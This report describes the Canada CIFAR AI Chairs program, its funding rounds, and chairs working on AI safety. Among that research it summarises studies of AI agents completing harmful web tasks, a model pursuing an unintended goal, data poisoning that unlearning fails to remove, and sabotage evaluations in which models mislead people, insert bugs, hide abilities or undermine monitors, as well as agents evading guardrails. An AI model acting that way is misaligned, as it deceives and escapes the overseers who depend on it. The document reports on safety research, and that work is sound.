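# The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and their work on AI safety

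## How the chairs program began, what it pays for and how chairs are appointed

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are professors at Canadian universities who hold five-year, renewable research awards in artificial intelligence (AI). The federal government funds the awards, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto non-profit founded in 1982, administers the money. Every chair belongs to one of three National AI Institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto, or the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. In May 2026 the program had 143 chairs. Their subjects range from drug discovery to robotics, and some work mainly on making AI systems safe.

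The program began with the federal budget of March 2017, which made Canada the first country to announce a national AI strategy. Under this Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), gave CIFAR $125 million. In an evaluation of its own spending, ISED (2022) put the chairs' share at $86.5 million, or 69%. The strategy also covered training programs and work on AI's effects on society.

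CIFAR says the program's goal is to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Retention was a concern. Galang (2019), in *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*, cited a report by the Montreal company Element AI on where researchers went after their PhDs, which found that 45% left Canada and 33% came in. By March 2021 the program had 105 chairs, including 55 recruits and 50 researchers it was meant to keep.

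The 2021 budget renewed the strategy with $443.8 million over ten years, including $162.2 million for the talent program that CIFAR administers. Another $125 million went to the Innovation Superclusters, a separate federal scheme for commercializing research, and $60 million to the three institutes to help companies use AI. The rest paid for computing capacity ($40 million), CIFAR's other research programs ($48 million) and technical standards ($8.6 million). News reports, such as BetaKit's *CIFAR appoints 8 new AI chairs*, have sometimes attributed the whole sum to CIFAR, although most of it went elsewhere. The talent program's share comes to about $16 million a year, almost exactly what CIFAR had been receiving for the strategy before, but the number of chairs has since grown by more than a third.

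### What an award pays for

CIFAR's agreements with the institutes allow four kinds of spending: pay and training for graduate students, a supplement to the chair's own salary, administrative costs such as travel and publication, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED examined the accounts of one institute from January 2019 to March 2021. The evaluators concluded that much of the funding supports graduate students, who received 42% of the money, but nearly as much, 40%, went to salary supplements. The supplements are unsurprising, since the program competes with foreign universities and technology companies for the same people. It is not known whether the other two institutes spend in the same proportions.

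Within those four categories the chairs choose their own research. In interviews for CIFAR, the roboticist Liam Paull called the funds "unrestricted", and David Rolnick said they had supported students in "high-risk harder-to-fund areas" (Brooks, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*). Yaoliang Yu made a similar point about riskier projects (Brooks, 2025, *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR*). These are recipients praising a funder on the funder's own website, so their enthusiasm should be given less weight. Their freedom to choose topics is consistent with the agreements, which restrict types of expense and not topics.

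The terms of an award don't oblige a chair to do safety research. When the second phase of the strategy began, BetaKit listed the priority areas as health, energy, the environment, fundamental science and the responsible use of AI. Safety fits under responsible use, and arguably under fundamental science too, but no chairs are reserved for it.

The awards are modest compared with those of big research chairs such as the Canada Excellence Research Chairs, another federal program, which pay $10 million over seven years. The May 2026 round awarded $24 million to 42 people, an average of about $570,000 each, or $114,000 a year over a five-year term, though individual amounts may differ a good deal. Most CIFAR chairs also have other public money. Of the 51 who answered ISED's question, 43 held grants from Canada's three federal granting councils, so the chair award is rarely the only funding behind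 a chair's paper.

### From nomination to award

An appointment starts when one of the institutes (Mila, Vector or Amii) nominates a researcher, who may already work in Canada or be someone a university is trying to hire.

Outside scientists on the International Scientific Advisory Committee then take part. The committee is as old as the program, and a 2018 version of CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page includes the biologist Shirley Tilghman among its members. It still exists, and CIFAR's *Director, AI Research*, a job notice from August 2025, lists supporting the committee "in nominations, reviews, and scientific oversight" among the director's duties. CIFAR makes the final decision and awards a five-year term. Chairs can be renewed when their terms end, and Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, reports five years of funding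 for both renewals and first appointments.

Only the institutes can nominate chairs, so their hiring plans shape who is appointed, most clearly at Amii. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, has described a push to recruit people from outside computer science who can bring AI into their own fields. An institute that wanted more safety researchers could make a similar push to recruit them.

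The institutes are best thought of as networks with a head office, since a chair may live far from the institute they belong to. Amii has chairs at the University of Regina and at Carleton University in Ottawa. At the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, some chairs belong to Amii and others to Vector.

### The rounds since 2018

CIFAR named the first 29 chairs in 2018 and another 17 in April 2019. The total reached 80 in the 2019–20 fiscal year. CIFAR named eight more in 2022, at the start of the renewed strategy, but accounts of that round conflict. BetaKit reported that seven of the eight were at Vector and one was at Amii, while The Logic's *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* listed McGill University and the Université de Montréal among their employers, and chairs at those two universities normally belong to Mila. *CIFAR welcomes five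 new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Sandusky, 2024) announced five new chairs in February 2024. CIFAR then held three rounds of appointments in the second half of 2025, mostly renewals.

The largest of the recent rounds came on May 21, 2026. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 42 chairs, 22 new and 20 renewed. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* reverses those two figures. Amii received 32 of the 42 awards, a figure also reported in its *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026).

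A smaller round of six new chairs followed in the autumn. University announcements identify most of them. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) announced Portelance's chair on October 16, and McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* named David Meger and AJung Moon in November. Peter West of UBC is very probably a fourth, since UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026) also dates from October. McGill also reported a renewal for the linguist Timothy O'Donnell, but he was already on CIFAR's May list, so he does not add to the total.

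| Date | Awards | Amii / Mila / Vector | Chairs in all | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 new | – | 29 | ISED |
| April 2019 | 17 new | – | 46 | Galang |
| 2019–20 | – | – | 80 | ISED |
| 2021 | Budget renewal, $162.2 million for talent | – | 105 (March) | ISED |
| 2022 | 8 new | Accounts conflict | – | BetaKit |
| February 2024 | 5 new | – | – | Sandusky |
| July 2025 | 2 new, 4 renewed | 0 / 0 / 6 | – | Brooks |
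| October 2025 | 2 new, 10 renewed | 0 / 9 / 3 | – | Brooks |
| December 2025 | 5 new, 6 renewed | 5 / 4 / 2 | – | Brooks |
| May 2026 | 22 new, 20 renewed ($24 million) | 32 / 5 / 5 | 143 | Davidson |
| Autumn 2026 | 6 new | – | – | McGill University |

CIFAR announced the total of 143 without a breakdown by institute, but most of the recent growth has been at Amii. In the four rounds from July 2025 to May 2026, Amii received 37 of the 71 awards, Mila 18 and Vector 16. Amii's share of the new chairs was much larger, at 23 of 31, with 6 going to Vector and only 2 to Mila. Nearly all of Mila's awards extended the terms of existing chairs.

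### The 2025 funding request and the plan for nearly 200 chairs

The May 2026 round used up the last of the $162.2 million. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes had asked the federal government for another $186 million to extend the program from 2031 to 2036, warning that Canada would soon have "no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment". The government did not immediately agree but promised a wider update of the national strategy, and for most of a year the program had no money committed for new chairs beyond its existing budget.

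Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, played down the risk when Hemmadi asked her about it in May. She said "There's no gap", because all current positions had funding until at least March 2027 and an extension within the fiscal year would arrive in time to renew them. But the July warning was about recruitment. CIFAR could keep its existing chairs for another year but had no money left to recruit new ones.

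On June 4, 2026, the government published its new strategy, AI for All. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* commits to increasing the program "from 130 to nearly 200 researchers", which is why some coverage reported about 70 extra posts. But CIFAR had counted 143 chairs two weeks earlier, and University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* used that figure as the starting point. From 143, the planned increase is fewer than 60. The 130 is probably an older count that nobody updated after the May round.

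CIFAR will have to appoint more chairs than the gap of fewer than 60 between its current total and its target of nearly 200, because chairs also leave. CIFAR's impact report for 2024–2025 listed 126 active chairs. The next four rounds added 31, which should have made 157, but the total in May 2026 was 143. Unless CIFAR counted differently on the two occasions, about 14 chairs left or reached the end of their terms in a little over a year. If chairs keep leaving at anything like that rate, CIFAR will need far more appointments than the current gap to reach its target.

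The commitment has no date and no separate sum. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, put the new money for the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body launched in November 2024, at over $200 million in total. University Affairs reported $130 million for commercialization programs at the institutes. Neither figure shows how much will go to the chairs. Some of the money has evidently reached them already, since HEC Montréal described the autumn appointments as part of AI for All.

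ISED evaluated whether the program had achieved its purpose, and its findings were favorable. Of the 52 chairs who answered a survey question about alternatives, 39 had considered a similar position abroad, either exclusively or alongside Canadian ones, which suggests that the awards compete with foreign offers. The survey's overall response rate was 30%. Interviewees described a reverse brain drain, with expatriates returning to Canada. But many of them ran the program or received funding from it, and the evaluators warned that such answers might be too positive.

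The evaluation also cites an index of migration among LinkedIn members with AI skills, on which Canada climbed 20 places between 2015 and 2019 to reach fourth. This is limited evidence of the program's effect, because most of that period came before CIFAR named its first chairs in 2018. At most, it suggests that the chairs helped sustain a movement that may already have been under way. The interviewees who credited the program with attracting recruits did, however, have good reason to know their colleagues' motives.

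Chairs who stay in Canada do not always work full time at a university. ISED found that the chance to hold a joint position in industry was one of the program's attractions, and CIFAR's directory lists company affiliations for a number of chairs, including Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. For safety research, the benefit is that some chairs get a close view of the systems they study, and the drawback is that some publicly funded researchers also have ties to the companies whose products need scrutiny.

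### Which chairs count as safety-relevant

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, from everyday malfunctions to a loss of human control. Alignment is the part of it concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs are unusual or deliberately chosen to mislead it. Privacy research is aimed at stopping a system from revealing information about the people whose data it uses, often through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm reveals. Fairness research involves finding and removing unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. Interpretability is research into why a model produces its outputs.

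From here on, a safety-relevant chair means one whose stated main research falls under any of those six headings, or who leads a project funded by the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR. CIFAR has no such category, and its directory lists each chair's name, university, institute and other affiliations, but no field of research. Davidson mentions "safe and trustworthy AI applications" among the things chairs work on but doesn't say how many chairs work on them. Any count therefore requires reading what chairs and their universities write about their work and judging which research is "main".

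Two of the autumn 2026 appointments show how hard it can be to decide whose work counts as AI safety. McGill University describes Moon's work as developing ways to evaluate the safety of robots before anyone deploys them, so she clearly counts. Meger builds robots that can operate in forests, oceans and other unpredictable places. This report does not count him because his stated aim is capable robots, but another reader could reasonably include him, since coping with the unexpected is close to the definition of robustness. CIFAR's own groupings don't help much with such cases. Its December 2025 announcement put one chair who works on fairness and another who works on privacy under "fundamental AI science", along with a statistician who studies the structure of complex data.

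The second half of the rule is easier to apply because project leaders are listed, but it has its own biases. It includes chairs who mainly work on other subjects but have taken on a single safety project, perhaps for a year or two. It also favors chairs who applied for this particular funding over those who do similar work with other grants. Totals under the rule are approximate, and a difference of one or two chairs between institutes means very little.

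## Chairs at Mila who work on safety

Mila, which Yoshua Bengio founded, has at least eleven chairs whose work is relevant to AI safety. Five of them lead or share a project funded by the CAISI Research Program, and the other six are included because their research field is relevant to safety.

| Chair | University | Main area | Subject of CAISI-funded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Non-agentic AI, interpretability | Hidden reasons behind what language models say |
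| Jackie Cheung | McGill | Natural language processing | Human control of AI coding tools |
| Golnoosh Farnadi | McGill | Fairness | – |
| Christian Gagné | Laval | Explaining model decisions | – |
| Gauthier Gidel | Université de Montréal | Adversarial robustness, alignment | Automated testing of language models |
| Foutse Khomh | Polytechnique Montréal | Software engineering for AI | Safety assurance for multimodal models |
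| David Krueger | Université de Montréal | Alignment | – |
| AJung Moon | McGill | Robot safety, responsible AI | – |
| Siva Reddy | McGill | Language models and web agents | – |
| Dhanya Sridhar | Université de Montréal | Causality and robustness | – |
| Jian Tang | HEC Montréal | Machine learning on graphs | False information in knowledge graphs |

CIFAR's directory listed eight of the eleven in July 2026. As for the other three, Davidson reported Sridhar's renewal in May 2026, CIFAR's *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* (2025) reported Tang's renewal, and Moon joined in the autumn.

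Three of the names are judgment calls. Reddy works on language processing in general and Sridhar on cause and effect in machine learning, though safety and robustness are prominent in their work. Gagné told Brooks that he would spend his renewed term on ways to "better understand and explain decisions of AI models", but that is still only a plan. A stricter count would leave out all three, for a total of eight.

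Catherine Régis is the most surprising omission, since she co-directs the CAISI Research Program. But she does not lead any of the funded projects, and her other chair is in health law and policy, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Adam Oberman, a McGill mathematician who has moved into AI safety, is missing because CIFAR's directory does not include him, although LawZero's staff page, *Adam Oberman*, lists him as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

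### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks. He now spends much of his effort on the risk that advanced AI escapes human control. He thinks the danger comes mainly from agency, meaning that an AI chooses actions to bring about some result. If training leaves an AI agent with a goal that differs even slightly from the intended one, deceiving people or resisting shutdown may help it reach that goal, and a more capable agent will be better at both.

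In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) proposed building Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world from observations but not act in it. It would have two parts: a world model that generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty as probabilities, so when the evidence supports several theories, the answer would reflect all of them.

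Scientist AI would differ from an ordinary language model in how it handles doubtful statements. Suppose a company's press release claims that its new drug is safe. A language model learns to continue text as people would, and further training teaches it to give answers that people like. Scientist AI would treat the press release as an observation to be explained. Perhaps the drug is safe, or perhaps the company wants to sell it and has left out a bad trial. The system would weigh these explanations against all the other information it has and estimate the probability that the drug is safe. It gains nothing from one answer over another. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* adds that the system is meant to have no memory or goals.

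Such a system could help scientists form hypotheses, but its most immediate use is as a guardrail. When an AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause a specified harm, and the software blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

Several theories may fit the data but predict different probabilities of harm. Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* To find a theory that is both plausible and alarming, one of their methods multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts and chooses the theory with the largest product.

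In an invented example, one theory has a probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, while a second has a probability of 10% and predicts a 50% chance. Averaging the two gives a risk of about 5%, which would pass a limit of 10%. The cautious method instead multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and chooses the theory with the larger product. The products are 0.0009 and 0.05, so it chooses the second theory, puts the risk at 50% and blocks the action. The paper proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data, an estimate of this kind will not fall below the true risk. However, the guardrail will also block some harmless actions, someone must define the harm in advance, and the calculation becomes very hard when the number of possible theories is enormous.

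In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a fuller safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a new mathematical framework. A proof of this sort covers any system that meets its assumptions, but only experiments can show whether a large neural network trained on real data would meet them.

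Bengio's CAISI-funded project is a step toward such a system. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes a plan to train AI to explain what people say by inferring the hidden reasons behind it and checking how accurate those explanations are. The project uses a generative flow network, a kind of model that Bengio's group introduced in 2021. Most training methods push a model toward the single highest-scoring answer, but a generative flow network learns to produce many answers, each roughly in proportion to its score. This is useful for a monitor because less likely but worrying explanations still appear in the sample. The project eventually aims to build a guardrail for AI agents. A plausible explanation may still be wrong, so the project depends heavily on how well it can check explanations.

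### The objection that agents will win anyway

Gwern Branwen (2016), an independent writer, made the main objection to non-agentic AI before Bengio's proposal. He argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only give advice will lose to systems that act, because customers want the task done and waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run. On this view, a safe system that does not act is possible but will not matter much, since companies will build agents anyway, as AI companies have since done.

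In the 2025 paper, Bengio proposes Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that people may build despite the risks. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) likewise describes a system meant to watch, judge and block models that businesses already run.

This answers the commercial objection fairly well, since nobody has to give up agents, but it loses part of the original appeal. The agent still has whatever goals it has acquired, and safety now depends on a monitor recognizing harm in the plans of a system that may be trying to evade detection. The monitor would probably have to know about as much as the agent, which makes it expensive, and it would protect people only where the agent's operator chose to install it or the law required it.

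### LawZero and its public money

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The organization started inside Mila, and many of its researchers still have ties there, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Gidel is also on its team. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million from philanthropic donors, which fits the US$30 million The Logic reported. The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant in August 2025. LawZero (2025) said the grant would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, and that Scientist AI could also help with drug discovery.

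Government support came later. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). LawZero could not say then how much support it was seeking.

The size of LawZero's funding became public on September 16, 2026. Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, reported $150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero (2026) gave the total as "up to" $300 million, so it may get less, although some headlines presented the full amount as money already received. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin, hire more researchers and set up its own computing capacity in Canada with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C.

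Canada's share alone is more than six times the total of the May 2026 awards. One chair's non-profit may receive nearly as much federal money as the whole ten-year budget of the talent program, which supports all the chairs. The comparison is a little unfair, since LawZero has to pay for large-scale computing and most chairs have other grants. Still, Canada has made a large bet on one approach to safety, and that approach has not yet produced a system that can do what Bengio hopes.

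The funding also complicates LawZero's claim to independence. BetaKit quotes LawZero as saying its non-profit structure insulates it from "market and government pressures". Two governments are now its largest known backers, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has presented Scientist AI as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity. Philanthropic money gives LawZero some protection, but far less than when it was the only source of funding.

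### Tests of language models and web agents

Other Mila chairs study systems that companies already sell, including how often these systems refuse harmful requests. Tur, Meade, Lù and colleagues (2025), including Reddy, tested AI agents that use websites. Their benchmark, *SafeArena*, has 250 harmless tasks and 250 harmful ones on four simulated websites. The harmful tasks cover misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks, and one running on Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba, completed 27.3%.

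Those rates measure skill as well as willingness, since an agent can fail a harmful task because it refused or because it got lost on the website. If the models become more skillful but refuse no more often, the rates will rise. Both models are also old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents on sale in late 2026. The paired design is still useful, because comparing harmful tasks with harmless ones helps to distinguish a cautious agent from an incompetent one.

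Gidel's funded project aims to make this sort of testing faster. People now do much of the search for weaknesses in language models by hand, which is slow. Gidel wants to automate it, drawing on methods first developed for image recognition, so that developers can find and fix more weaknesses before release. His chair also supports work outside safety. When Brooks asked him what the award had made possible, Gidel singled out theoretical work on generative models that learn from their own output.

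Tang works with Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Benjamin Fung of McGill on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. Search engines and chatbots draw on these graphs, so a false link planted in one can spread into many answers. The team plans to design defenses that detect planted links and limit the damage. Brooks's announcement describes the funded projects' plans as of June 2025 and is too early to show whether any of them succeeded.

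Krueger, who became a chair in October 2025, works on alignment more directly. He also helped develop the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control to AI bit by bit. Some of his best-known earlier work shows how a system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Krueger and colleagues, describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The agent appeared to have learned to collect the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still played skillfully, but in pursuit of a goal that nobody had chosen. A video game is very different from a commercial AI system, but the experiment shows why good behavior in training is weak evidence of a good goal.

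### Fairness

Farnadi is the only chair in the group who works mainly on fairness. In *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024), she, Ganesh, Gohar and Cheng examined techniques for reducing bias in models, such as one that decides who gets a loan. Researchers usually compare these techniques under one fixed set of conditions and pick the best one. When the team varied the conditions, including each algorithm's settings and the random numbers that start its training, the fairness scores changed considerably. With suitable settings, most of the techniques performed about equally well.

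A published ranking of techniques is therefore a poor guide for a bank or regulator choosing one. Requiring a particular technique would make little sense if its advantage came from how the comparison was run. Testing the finished system on the population it will serve would be better. The study does not settle what a fair outcome is, and the common mathematical definitions of fairness can conflict.

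### Safety engineering for software and robots

Khomh, Cheung and Moon approach safety as engineers, asking how a whole product fails and who will notice. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues (2025), including Khomh, examined 333 bugs in code written by three language models and sorted them into ten patterns. Some patterns, such as forgetting an unusual case, are familiar from human programmers, while others, such as calling a function that does not exist, are more typical of AI. The team then surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers to check whether the patterns matched their experience.

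The three models were early, and newer models make many of these mistakes less often. The sample also contains only code that failed, so it cannot show how common bugs are. Reviewers and makers of testing tools can use it as a checklist.

Khomh's CAISI-funded project extends this work to multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. He is working on it with Lei Ma and Randy Goebel of the University of Alberta. They are developing benchmarks and tests for robotics, software coding and autonomous driving, where the models are too complex for existing methods of safety assurance.

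Cheung and his McGill colleague Jin Guo are studying the same problem from the programmer's side. They plan to ask software engineers how they work with AI coding tools, design interfaces with them and test whether those interfaces give the engineers more control. CIFAR's directory lists Microsoft, which sells such tools, among Cheung's affiliations.

Moon's lab borrows from aviation and car manufacturing, which have established ways to assess a complete system before anyone uses it. McGill University notes that AI and robotics still lack widely adopted equivalents. In one established method, failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a system part by part and work out how each could fail and how bad the result would be. In another, system theoretic process analysis, they look for accidents that happen when every part works but the parts interact badly.

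In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby, Smart and colleagues, including Moon, interviewed 30 industry practitioners about both methods. The interviews suggested that the methods could add structure to companies' often inconsistent assessment of social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of AI development. The practitioners were giving first reactions and had not yet used the methods on their own products, so the study shows that the idea is plausible but not that it prevents harm. Moon also leads a project on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics companies.

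### Where Mila is strong and where it is thin

Mila is strongest in language models and the agents built on them, which Bengio, Cheung, Gidel and Reddy all study in some form. It also has an unusually practical group in safety engineering. Privacy is the clearest gap, as none of the eleven chairs has it as a main area. Coverage of interpretability is also thin. Bengio and Gagné both want better explanations of what models say or decide, but neither project is mainly about working out what happens inside a neural network. Farnadi is the only fairness specialist, so if she left, the subject would have no chair.

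Mila chairs took part in five of the ten projects in the CAISI Research Program's first round but have been absent from its later awards. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four alignment grants, none of which went to a Mila chair. This is odd, since Bengio and Krueger are both at Mila. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* lists no Mila chair among the leaders of the two larger teams. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes eight projects, including one led by Jean-François Godbout of Mila, who is not a chair. That round was for the social sciences and humanities, where Mila has few chairs, so their absence is less surprising. Their absence from the alignment grants is harder to explain without knowing who applied. With LawZero's new funding, some of Mila's alignment researchers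 may have less need of a one-year grant of $165,000.

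## Chairs at the Vector Institute and Amii who work on safety

The Vector Institute in Toronto has at least nine chairs whose work is relevant to safety, and Amii in Edmonton has at least eight. Both are strong in privacy, which is Mila's clearest gap. Vector also has chairs who study the long-term risks of advanced AI. Much of the work at Amii is on how to measure whether a system is safe and how far to trust the result.

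### The nine chairs at Vector

| Chair | University | Main area | Subject of CAISI-funded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Toronto | AI for chemistry | Safety of automated laboratories |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Alignment, long-term effects of AI | – |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Alignment, influence of training data | – |
| Xi He | Waterloo | Privacy in databases | – |
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Causality and language models | Groups of AI agents; social context in language models |
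| Gautam Kamath | Waterloo | Privacy and robust statistics | – |
| Sheila McIlraith | Toronto | Automated reasoning and decisions | Formal rules for AI agents |
| Nicolas Papernot | Toronto | Privacy and security | – |
| Tim Rudner | Toronto | Robustness and interpretability | – |

CIFAR's directory listed the first eight in July 2026, and Davidson reported Rudner's nomination in May. The total includes Aspuru-Guzik, Jin and McIlraith because they lead funded projects. It would be six if based on research field alone.

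Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI and law, would have been a tenth. In June 2025 Brooks described her as a chair with a funded project that uses debate between AI agents to improve their reasoning about social norms. She was missing from the directory a year later, and CIFAR has not said why. The likely reason is her move to Johns Hopkins University in the United States, on leave from Toronto, since the program is for researchers at Canadian universities. The Vector Institute still listed her as a faculty member in June 2026, so she may have lost the chair without leaving Vector.

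### Differential privacy

Removing names from medical records does not reliably protect patients, because someone can often identify them by matching the remaining details with other data. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. An algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

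The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Suppose a hospital publishes a study with ε = 1 and δ = 0. If a patient stays out of the study, there is a 1% chance that its results will lead an insurer to raise her premium. If she takes part, that chance can rise to at most about 2.7%, because ε = 1 lets it grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The study may still find that smokers get more cancer, which could affect her if she smokes, whether or not she took part.

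Privacy losses add up, so a second study of the same kind brings the total ε to 2 and raises the limit on her risk to about 7.4%. At ε = 5 the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is no protection against this outcome. A company that advertises differential privacy without stating its ε has therefore told its customers very little about how well their data is protected.

Algorithms usually meet the guarantee by adding random noise. One patient can change a count of people with a disease by at most one, so the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. Noise of that second size hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but could make a count of 20 useless, so it is hardest to get both strong privacy and useful results for small groups.

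Training a neural network privately is harder, because the network can absorb details from millions of records. CIFAR's page *Nicolas Papernot* highlights one solution that Papernot helped develop, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It divides the private data among many "teacher" models, which vote on how to label a set of public examples. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns only from the winning labels. Since each person's data goes to only one teacher, it can change at most one vote. Papernot also works on similar privacy guarantees for databases, and Kamath studies how much they reduce accuracy in statistics.

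### Getting a model to forget

People sometimes ask a company to delete their data after a model has learned from it. Papernot told Brooks that his group had pioneered "machine unlearning" for deep neural networks, which aims to remove the data's influence without retraining the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, including Papernot, split the training data into parts and trained a separate model on each. With 20 parts, deleting one record means retraining about a twentieth of the system. The removal is exact, but the combined models can be less accurate than one model trained on all the data.

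Developers of large models therefore tend to prefer approximate methods, which adjust the finished model. Kamath helped test these methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, which Pawelczyk, Di, Lu and colleagues presented in 2025. The team trained image classifiers and language models on data that included poisoned examples, which are altered to make a model misbehave. They then gave each unlearning method the exact examples to remove. If a method worked, the model should have behaved as though it had never been trained on them. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even when allowed a large amount of computation.

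Poisoned data is a harsh test because attackers design it to have an unusually large effect, so an ordinary person's record may be easier to erase. Even so, a regulator shouldn't accept a company's word that an approximate method has deleted someone's data.

### Alignment research and ties to Anthropic

Grosse also studies how training data shapes a model, but he does so to explain its behavior. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues estimated which training passages had most affected a given answer. In small models, these passages often shared words with the answer, while in larger models they were more likely to share its ideas. The method relies on heavy approximation, but it could help researchers tell whether a model that says it wants to avoid shutdown is copying a particular story or drawing on something more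 general.

Duvenaud and Grosse both contributed to *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), by Benton, Wagner, Christiansen and colleagues. The team tested whether a model could mislead people into bad decisions, slip bugs into code, hide its abilities or undermine the monitoring of other models. They concluded that modest safeguards were enough for two Claude models of the time, but that more capable models would probably need stronger ones.

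The AI company Anthropic ran that study on its own models, and CIFAR's directory still lists Anthropic among Grosse's affiliations. Few outsiders could have done the work, because it required close access to the models. But a company has an interest in finding its safeguards sufficient, so people it does not pay should check the result.

Rudner is newer to the program. The homepage *Tim G. J. Rudner* lists robustness, interpretability and "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems whose work is too large or difficult for people to check unaided.

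### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, describes an AI catastrophe without a coup, whereas many other accounts involve a system that deceives its makers and seizes power. Duvenaud and Mila's Krueger are among the paper's six authors.

Their argument starts from the idea that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Elections and laws matter too, but part of their strength comes from people's ability to strike, refuse to fight or stop paying taxes.

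If AI comes to do most work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as has happened in some states that depend on oil revenue. Competition speeds up the change, because a company that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Effects in one area also spread to others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-generated media can make those laws popular. People might eventually be unable to regain control, or even to meet their basic needs, without anyone having planned it.

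One objection is that alignment in the ordinary sense would solve most of the problem, because people with well-aligned AI could ask it for help. An assistant could warn its user that a proposed law would hurt her, explain why, and help her organize against it with millions of others. People would still have votes, and many would own shares in the companies that were doing so well.

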